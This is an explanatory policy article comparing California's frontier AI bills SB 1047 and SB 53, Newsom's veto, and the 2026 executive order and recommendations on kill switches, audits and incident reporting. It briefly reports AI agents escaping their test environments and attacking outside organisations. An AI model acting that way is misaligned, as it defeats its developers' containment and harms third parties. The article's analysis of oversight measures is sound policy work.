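# What California gave up in moving from SB 1047 to SB 53

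## What did SB 1047 and SB 53 say, and whom did they cover?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The Legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

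SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause mass-casualty harm, with outside auditors checking their compliance. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and requires the biggest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The legislature approved SB 1047, but it never took effect, so Californians did not lose any existing protection. The state gave up the protections in that bill that SB 53, the law now in force, does not include.

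The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the final wording of the vetoed bill. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a page from a bill-tracking service, reproduces the statute's text as the Secretary of State filed it. The exact wording matters because several widely read summaries get thresholds and definitions wrong.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The most capable foundation models at a given time are usually called frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) attributes most progress in AI to scaling, which means using more resources for training, so the frontier models at any time are generally the ones that took the most computation to train.

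Both texts turn that observation into a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. These are the arithmetic operations that gradually adjust a model's weights during training, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. The threshold applies to the total over the whole of training, although the committee's analysis wrongly describes it as operations per second. SB 1047 separately uses a speed to define a computing cluster, which must have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that maximum, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

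Although the worry is about what a model can do, the thresholds count computing operations, largely because of timing. Nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, but a developer has to plan its computing budget in advance. SB 1047 needed a test that developers could apply early because its duties began before training did. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology, when it reviews the thresholds, to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Counting operations does fairly well on all three criteria.

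The 10^26 threshold works less well as a measure of danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would fall below it, even though US government testing found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. The Assembly committee had listed a DeepSeek model among its examples of frontier models. Better algorithms could also put more dangerous models under 10^26 over time. The European Union's AI Act sets its default threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

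The threshold has also covered more models as the industry has grown. In its June 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill targeted models so advanced that none was yet known to exist. By October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that a few models had crossed the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

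### SB 1047, from training to enforcement

SB 1047's main section, 22603, sets out a developer's duties by stage of a model's life. Before starting to train a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, including by skilled and well-resourced attackers. It would also have needed a way to shut the model down promptly and a written safety and security protocol.

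The rest of the scheme depended heavily on that protocol. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure for the risk of critical harm, describe the conditions for a shutdown, and state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. A catch-all clause, 22603(a)(8), also required the developer to take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

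More duties applied before the developer put the model to use. Public release triggered them, but so did any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, which would have caught a company running a new model only for its own staff. The developer had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests;
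- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to it.

Section 22603(c) also prohibited the developer from using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Every year, the developer also had to review its protocol, re-evaluate its safeguards, hire a third-party auditor (from January 2026) and send the Attorney General a compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to report any AI safety incident within 72 hours.

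Section 22604 of SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. Section 22606 would have let the Attorney General sue for damages and court orders. If a violation did harm or imminently threatened public safety, the Attorney General could also have sought penalties scaled to the cost of the computing used in training. Section 22607 would have protected whistleblowers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations on audits and coverage.

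### SB 53, from framework to penalties

SB 53 ties no duty to the start of training. Its central requirement, in section 22757.12, is that large frontier developers write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses to identify catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its security for unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it runs internally.

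The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The Assembly committee read this as setting no particular standard and only requiring developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. On that reading, a developer could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by stating that it uses none. But a large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. It may rewrite the framework, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

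At or before the release of a new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report. The basic version has seven items:

- the developer's website;
- a way for members of the public to make contact;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on use.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

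Section 22757.13 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New Labor Code sections, beginning at 1107, protect employees who work on these risks and report them. Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek.

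### Who is covered

Both bills set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, but they add different financial tests. Under SB 1047, training the model also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. SB 53 instead uses the developer's revenue to determine how many duties apply. It covers every frontier developer to some extent, but the full set of duties applies only to those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

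SB 1047's cost test would have raised the size threshold for coverage as computing got cheaper. A price of $100 million for 10^26 operations works out to one dollar per 10^18. While computing costs more than that, any training run over 10^26 operations also passes the cost test. Once it costs less, a model has to be larger than 10^26 to reach $100 million and be covered. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the number of operations by regulation, but the $100 million minimum, adjusted for inflation, would have stayed. SB 53 has no minimum training cost, but it also gives no agency the power to change its thresholds. The Department of Technology makes an annual recommendation, and the Legislature has to act on it.

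SB 1047 also covered companies that built on someone else's covered model. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) became a developer too if they used at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Smaller fine-tunes were meant to count as "derivatives" of the original. But the enrolled text applies the $10 million minimum to fine-tuned derivatives as well, so, read literally, a cheaper fine-tune was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, since inexpensive retraining is one way to remove a model's safeguards. The original developer's testing procedure still had to address later modifications, whatever they cost.

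SB 53 has no separate fine-tuning threshold and instead adds the computation used in fine-tuning to that used in the original training. A general-purpose model that took 8×10^25 operations in its first training run and another 3×10^25 in reinforcement learning (training by reward) is a frontier model, at 1.1×10^26. Under SB 1047 its status would have been arguable, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the person has used or intends to use, so a company that spends 3×10^25 operations retraining another firm's frontier model seems to fall outside it. The developer of a huge but specialised model also seems to fall outside it, since SB 53 covers only foundation models, while SB 1047 covered AI models of any kind.

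A hypothetical start-up has raised $2 billion from investors and had $30 million in revenue last year. It trains a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations, which cost $180 million at cloud prices.

SB 1047 covers the start-up regardless of its revenue, because the model meets both of the bill's tests for coverage. The start-up must have a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training the model, and must assess the model before using it. It must also undergo the same annual audit as other covered developers. It may not release the model if doing so poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

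Under SB 53 the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the seven-item report and report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against protected whistleblowers. It does not need a framework or have to publish risk assessments. Its duties are weakly enforced, because the penalty in section 22757.15 applies only to "a large frontier developer". If the start-up hides an incident, it breaks the law but faces no fine under that section. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers, which misstates the text but is close to right about who can be fined.

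Small changes to the example change the result. If a company with $10 billion in revenue controls the start-up, their revenues are combined and every SB 53 duty applies; a minority investor's revenue does not count. If computing prices halve, the same training run costs $90 million and drops out of SB 1047, while nothing changes under SB 53. So neither law simply covers more than the other. Still, the Legislature's findings in SB 53 refer to sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier", and the start-up here is small only in revenue, with a model at the frontier.

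### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

Each text defines the dangers it covers. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as an outcome, and its duties concerned unreasonable risks of that outcome, while SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that must be foreseeable and material.

Critical harm had four routes, and a covered model or derivative had to cause or materially enable the harm:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, created or used in a way that results in mass casualties;
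- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, carried out by a model or with its precise instructions, that result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, where a human doing the same would commit a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

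The bill never defines "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many were enough.

SB 53 replaces that phrase with a figure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing one of the same kinds of weapon; carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

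SB 53 doubled the dollar threshold and dropped the catch-all for comparable harms. It also narrowed the coverage of cyberattacks. If a person brought down a power grid by following a model's precise instructions, SB 1047 covered the case if the damage was large enough. SB 53 generally does not, because its cyberattack provision requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 is broader in other ways. It counts serious injuries towards its casualty total, covers a weapon that does $1 billion of damage but kills nobody, and lists a model's escape from control as a separate route to qualifying harm.

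Both definitions exclude harm from information that the public could get elsewhere. Under SB 1047, this meant information an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model, so the output of a smaller AI model might have counted as such a source. SB 53 closes that gap by requiring a source other than a foundation model. Both also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. SB 53 adds exclusions for lawful federal government activity and for losses in equity value, so a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

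Summaries often misstate the casualty figure. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives it as 50 or more deaths, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) as more than 50 deaths. The statute counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that kills ten people and seriously injures 45 would meet its threshold but not either of these. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* changes the figure to "50 or more people" and, more seriously, presents the routes as alternatives to it, when the statute requires both a route and the specified scale of harm. Under the Forum's version, any expert-level help with a weapon would be a catastrophic risk, however small the likely harm.

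### The omitted provisions

The table compares the main provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped or weakened with their replacements in SB 53, if any. Later state action has not yet filled the gaps. Two September 2026 laws regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The shutdown and independent-testing rules described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* are recommendations for future bills.

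| SB 1047 section | What it required | What SB 53 has in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 22603(a)(8), (b)(3) | Reasonable care against critical harm | Duty to follow own framework |
| 22603(c) | No use or release at unreasonable risk | Nothing |
| 22603(a)(1) | Cybersecurity before training | Description of security practices |
| 22603(a)(2) | Full shutdown capability | Nothing |
| 22603(a)(3) | Safety protocol before training | Framework, not tied to training |
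| 22603(b)(2) | Replicable test records | Published summaries |
| 22603(e) | Annual third-party audit | Description of third-party use |
| 22603(f) | Signed annual compliance statement | Nothing |
| 22603(g) | Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days; fewer kinds of incident |
| 22604 | Customer checks by computing clusters | Nothing |
| 22606(a)(1) | Penalties up to 10%, then 30%, of compute cost | Up to $1 million per violation |
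| 22606(a)(4)–(5) | Court orders and damages | Court orders in whistleblower cases |
| 22606(c) | Ban on contracts shifting liability | Nothing |
| 22607 | Whistleblower cover for contractors and advisers | Employees with risk duties only |
| Government Code 11547.6 | Board; thresholds updated by regulation | Annual advice to the Legislature |

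## Why did Newsom veto SB 1047, sign SB 53 and later reopen the question?

SB 1047 had lost several of its stronger provisions before it reached Newsom. Wiener introduced it in February 2024 and spent six months amending it, mostly to meet objections from AI companies and investors.

### The concessions of 2024

The first version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any other model likely to roughly match the performance of one trained on that scale in 2024. Critics objected that as algorithms improved, smaller and cheaper models would meet the performance test each year, and rules meant for the largest companies would eventually apply to start-ups and university labs. Wiener dropped the test and added the $100 million minimum for training costs.

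Early drafts included what came to be called the limited duty exemption. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could rule out dangerous capabilities in its model. Opponents said that nobody could honestly certify this, least of all before training. After legislators removed the exemption, developers no longer had to vouch for a model's harmlessness, but they also had no way to exempt a covered model from the duties.

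The largest concessions came in mid-August, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Earlier drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to receive developers' certifications and issue guidance. The committee cut the division from the bill and kept only the Board of Frontier Models. It also replaced a requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar standard of reasonable care, and removed the criminal penalties for perjury.

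The amendments also allowed the Attorney General to seek civil penalties only if a violation had caused actual harm or posed an imminent threat. Previously, the Attorney General could have sought them for a violation that had hurt nobody. Without harm or an imminent threat, court orders were now the main remedy.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had asked in July for the bill to drop the Division and reduce enforcement before harm occurred. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Most of the bill's other industry opponents continued to oppose it.

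### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Its best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who considered it close to the minimum regulation for a technology that could cause mass casualties. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, also backed it, arguing that the state should regulate AI like any other product that may endanger the public. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill.

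OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers out of the state, and that Congress should handle risks to national security. Meta's main concern was open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer then cannot control what others do with the weights, and Meta feared liability for their misuse. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator made a similar case on behalf of start-ups, which often build on open models.

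Some of the opposition came from researchers and from Newsom's own party. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would hurt open-source development and academic research. Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, partly because they considered methods for testing models too immature to base legal duties on. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed.

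Twelve days before the veto, Newsom said at a conference in San Francisco that he was worried about a chilling effect on the industry, particularly on open-source developers.

### The veto message, tested against SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He endorsed safety protocols, enforceable consequences for bad actors and, if Congress did not act, a California-only law. He also agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as quoted by CalMatters. He objected to how SB 1047 chose what to regulate, its likely effect on innovation and the evidence behind it.

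Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 is open to the same criticism because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Newsom could fairly reply that a badly placed threshold matters less when the duties it triggers are light. A company covered by mistake under SB 53 has to publish some documents, whereas under SB 1047 it might have had to hold back a model. But light duties reduce the burden on companies without helping a member of the public who assumes that the law covers every dangerous model.

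Newsom also warned that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. That could well be true, but it is a reason to cover more models, and SB 53 does not cover these. Unlike SB 1047, it leaves out specialised models of any size. Wiener's first draft had a clause on models with similar performance that would have met part of Newsom's objection, but he had removed it to reassure the industry.

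Newsom's next objection was that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He was describing a different kind of law, one that regulates an AI system used in hiring or medicine according to what could go wrong there. Such a law is hard to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, who does not know all the ways customers will use it. SB 1047's central duties also concerned mass-casualty harm, regardless of the task the model was performing. SB 53 does not distinguish between settings either. Its closest provision requires developers to list a model's intended uses.

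Newsom added that regulation had to adapt as the technology changed. SB 1047 was arguably better at this, since a state agency could have updated the bill's computing threshold without new legislation. In announcing SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) said the law would keep up through the Department of Technology's annual recommendations, which are not binding.

SB 53 does meet the veto message's two remaining objections. The first was that SB 1047 might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement". SB 53 is a disclosure law, so it interferes less with what companies build and release. The second was that California should first have an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, which Newsom commissioned on the day of the veto. The message's arguments about size and setting count against both bills, so they don't explain why he rejected one and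 signed the other. SB 53's lighter duties explain his decisions better, as does the fact that it followed a study he had ordered.

### The Working Group's report

In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, the press release issued with the veto, the governor's office named three people to lead that study: Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June.

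The group did not argue for or against any particular bill, so its report does not vindicate the veto or endorse SB 53, which at that point contained little of what Newsom later signed.

The report's best-known principle is "trust but verify". AI developers know much more about their models than legislators or the public do, so the group wanted policy to draw on what developers disclose. But developers have reasons to play down what they find. The group cited the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had internal evidence of the harm their products did while the public argued without it. It concluded that disclosures need to be checked against other sources of information, and discussed three: whistleblowers, reports of incidents after release, and third-party assessments.

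The group did not think a company's tests of its own models were enough. Outsiders are more independent and more numerous, and they have a wider range of expertise than any one company can hire. But a company's terms of service may let it suspend the account of a researcher who probes its model for weaknesses, so the group recommended a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Some research on software security already has similar protection. Outside testing of models is different from SB 1047's audit, which concerned legal compliance. Still, CalMatters sums up the group's conclusion as a need for evaluation by an independent outside party, which SB 53 does not require.

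The group also considered whom a law should cover. It judged training computation the most useful of the measures based on cost, but advised combining it with others, such as a model's tested capabilities or its effects in use. It was wary of general thresholds based on the developer's size. A small company can build a very capable model, like the start-up with $30 million in revenue to which most of SB 53 does not apply.

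Scott Singer, one of the report's lead writers, told CalMatters at the time that recent reports on AI capabilities did not indicate an immediate risk but showed how fast the technology was advancing. Wiener's office said in the same story that it was considering which of the report's recommendations to put into his new bill.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

That bill was SB 53, which Wiener introduced in January 2025 without any of SB 1047's central duties. It proposed protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that had also been part of SB 1047. Its sponsors included Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, two of the three groups that had sponsored SB 1047.

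In July, about three weeks after the Working Group's final report, Wiener expanded SB 53. The new text required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, report on new models at release and notify the state of serious incidents within 15 days. It also extended whistleblower protection to contractors. It let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation and seek civil penalties, but left the amount blank.

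The last substantial changes came in early September, during negotiations with the governor's office. They removed a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030, the Attorney General's power to update the bill's coverage, and whistleblower protection for contractors. They also added the $500 million revenue test, which exempted smaller frontier developers from most of the duties.

To verify what developers disclose, SB 53 kept the Working Group's incident reports and a reduced form of its whistleblower protections. On third-party assessment, it requires developers only to describe their approach. The removed audit requirement would have brought SB 53 closer to SB 1047 than any other provision, but it would not have applied for more than four years, so it imposed no immediate burden on anyone. Its removal suggests that the objection was to mandatory audits themselves, not just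 their timing.

Industry opposition to SB 53 was milder than it had been to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's. Trade groups still objected to a separate state regime. The Legislature passed the bill on 13 September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

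### The order of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order that reopened several of the questions he had settled with the veto. It followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations. The order directed the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to consult experts and recommend changes to state law on four subjects:

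- a "kill switch" that would let a developer shut off a frontier model in an emergency;
- outside evaluators stationed at AI companies;
- independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires;
- a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report, to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives more detail on the first three. The experts were to study whether a kill switch was technically feasible and effective, and whether an independent party could keep verifying that it worked. The evaluators would be designated verification organisations that periodically audited the labs on site. Verification might extend beyond the frameworks to companies' transparency reports and risk assessments. The order also set 2027 deadlines for implementing two new state laws on AI auditors.

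The order imposed no new duty on any developer. Companies did not have to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. CBS News and most other outlets give 16 November as the deadline for the recommendations, but UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, a summary of an Al Jazeera report, gives 15 November.

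SB 1047 contained some version of everything on this list except the permanent presence of evaluators. Its reportable incidents, for example, included events that raised the risk of critical harm without hurting anyone. Wiener welcomed the order and said he was glad his 2024 framework was still guiding policy. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, quoted by UA.News, considered the vetoed bill more specific because it required safeguards before training began, while the order dealt with ways of stopping a model.

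Newsom could say that he had been consistent. He had asked for empirical evidence in 2024, and by September 2026 there was much more of it. Models had got out of the environments meant to contain them, which few people in 2024 could have done more than forecast. But he had also agreed in his veto message that the state should act before a catastrophe, and that is harder to square with the veto. A shutdown capability and an audit are precautions, so they should be in place before incidents prove the need for them. Politics may also have played a part. CalMatters describes the order as a response to growing public alarm and Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028.

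### The November recommendations

Newsom's administration delivered the recommendations on 18 November 2026 in an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. The table compares the main proposals, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and CalMatters describe them, with SB 1047 and SB 53.

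| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must have the capability | Nothing | Developer must demonstrate it; state could order its use |
| Outside checks | Annual audit of compliance | Description of any third-party use | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Choice of auditor | Developer hires | No audit | State licenses auditors and might assign them |
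| Safety standards | Developer's protocol, plus reasonable care | Developer's own framework | Baseline set by the state |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Included contractors and advisers | Employees with risk duties | Adds contractors and former employees |
| AI used to develop AI | No specific rule | No specific limit | Disclosure of computing used; power to impose a cap |

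In several places the proposals go further than the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it gave no official the power to order an immediate shutdown without going to court. The November report proposes giving the state that power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The state might also choose which auditor examines which company. Under SB 1047 the developer would have picked and paid its own auditor, and an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

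The proposed cap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human input. Neither earlier text includes a similar provision. The report proposes that the state hold this power in reserve: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." *Newsom*, a campaign page by AI Special Session, quotes this line but calls for an immediate cap, arguing that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late to act.

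The recommendations that CalMatters lists leave out other parts of SB 1047, namely its general duty of reasonable care, its customer checks for computing clusters and its penalties scaled to the cost of training. Under the recommendations, the state would set standards in advance and use auditors to enforce them, and liability would stay roughly as it is under SB 53.

Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation. Its statement came from Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 Working Group and was by then the company's chief global affairs officer.

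### The incoming governor and Congress

None of these recommendations had become law by 2 December 2026, and Newsom had not called a special session on them. In late November he said he wanted the Legislature to act within 30 days because waiting for the next administration would delay action by five or six months, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). On 1 December he said he would issue another executive order the following week. The order would let state agencies begin the administrative work for laws that the Legislature had yet to pass, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

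Newsom had little time left for a special session. The old Legislature's term had ended on 30 November, and all its pending bills had lapsed. Chris Micheli, a specialist in California's legislative process, said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new Legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office that day. Micheli expected legislators to leave AI until then and to follow Becerra's wishes on how fast to move.

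Becerra has committed to most of the programme. He called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Newsom says four legislators have drafted bills based on the report. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker a bill on the pace of AI development. Wiener won Pelosi's seat in Congress in November, so he will not be in Sacramento to vote on the bills, but he has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress.

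Congress could still override any AI law California passes, but in late 2026 no federal statute pre-empted SB 53, and the Trump administration was relying on executive action to try to displace state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, was reworking it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

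## What changes without a duty of reasonable care?

The November 2026 recommendations would restore several of SB 1047's requirements, but not its general duty of reasonable care. The duty mattered because it would have let a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough, and SB 53 has no equivalent. SB 1047 took the duty from negligence law, which applies to AI developers anyway, so the veto removed only part of it.

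### Reasonable care in ordinary law

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone else. A person who sues for it generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused them harm. The duty is usually to take the precautions a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian at night is probably liable if the headlights were off, but isn't liable just because the collision happened.

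How much care is reasonable depends on the likely harm and the cost of preventing it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $5 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident. If the accident would do $500 million of damage, the safeguard saves $500,000 on average, and a careful company might do without it. If the accident would do $50 billion of damage, the safeguard saves $50 million on average, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, but the same standard can still require much more of a developer when the possible harm is enormous.

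Reasonable care is milder than strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. It is also more flexible than a government checklist of precautions. The blogger thezvi, a supporter of the bill, stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer would not have had to prove its model safe or prevent every possible harm.

### The duty in SB 1047

SB 1047 required reasonable care before training, through the catch-all clause in section 22603(a)(8), and again before use or release, through the duties to put safeguards in place (22603(b)(3)) and to make harm traceable to the model (22603(b)(4)). The written protocol also had to specify protections that would satisfy the duty of care if carried out successfully (22603(a)(3)(A)). A developer whose protocol was plainly too weak would therefore have broken the law before training anything.

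The ban in 22603(c) on using or releasing a model at unreasonable risk went further than the duty of care, because it depended on how dangerous the model still was, however hard the developer had tried to make it safe. Suppose a developer finds that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. It adds every safeguard known to the field, but testers still get past them within hours. The developer has arguably taken reasonable care over its safeguards, as (b)(3) required, but (c) would still have barred it from releasing the model.

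The ban had an exception for training and reasonable evaluation, because a developer often has to build and test a model to find out how dangerous it is. During training and evaluation, the developer's main obligations were the precautions in 22603(a), including the catch-all duty of care.

The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document favourable to the bill, explains it circularly as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. A court would probably have weighed the likelihood and scale of the harm against the model's benefits, as courts do in negligence cases. The bill listed considerations for judges deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but none for applying the ban, its most restrictive provision.

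### How a court would have judged care

Section 22606(b) of the text the California Legislature passed lists four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of other companies whose models were similarly powerful;
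- how thoroughly it had investigated, documented, assessed and managed the risk of critical harm.

The section calls these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could have ruled against a developer with an excellent protocol, or for one that had departed from its protocol for a good reason. The court could also have considered factors not on the list, such as the cost of a precaution.

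Comparing a developer with its competitors would have given the Attorney General a practical way to argue a case. If two leading companies had outside biologists test whether their models could help someone make weapons, and a third did not, the third would have had to explain why. Anyone could have made the comparison from the published protocols. A company that improved its protocol would have raised the standard for its competitors.

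The comparison could also have helped developers defend themselves if every company had skipped the same precaution, since each could have pointed to the others. In the negligence case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although few tug companies supplied them at the time. SB 1047 would have allowed the same result, because it did not make the comparison conclusive. It also required developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies, which would have given courts a reference point outside the industry, although developers could have decided not to follow that guidance.

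### A company's own promises

SB 53 lets developers set their own safety standards. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one. The framework must describe how the company applies mitigations and reviews their adequacy before a release, but no provision requires the mitigations to be adequate.

Suppose two companies train similar models. The first promises in its framework not to release its model until outside experts have tried for a month to extract weapons instructions and failed. The second promises only that its executives will review the test results before deciding whether to release. In both cases, the experts break the safeguards within a week, and the company releases the model anyway. The first company has violated SB 53, but the second has complied because its executives reviewed the results before the release.

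Under SB 1047, a court assessing the second company's protocol would have counted the weak promise against the company. Both releases would have been illegal if the remaining risk was unreasonable. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to recommend vaguer promises, which would have been legally risky under SB 1047.

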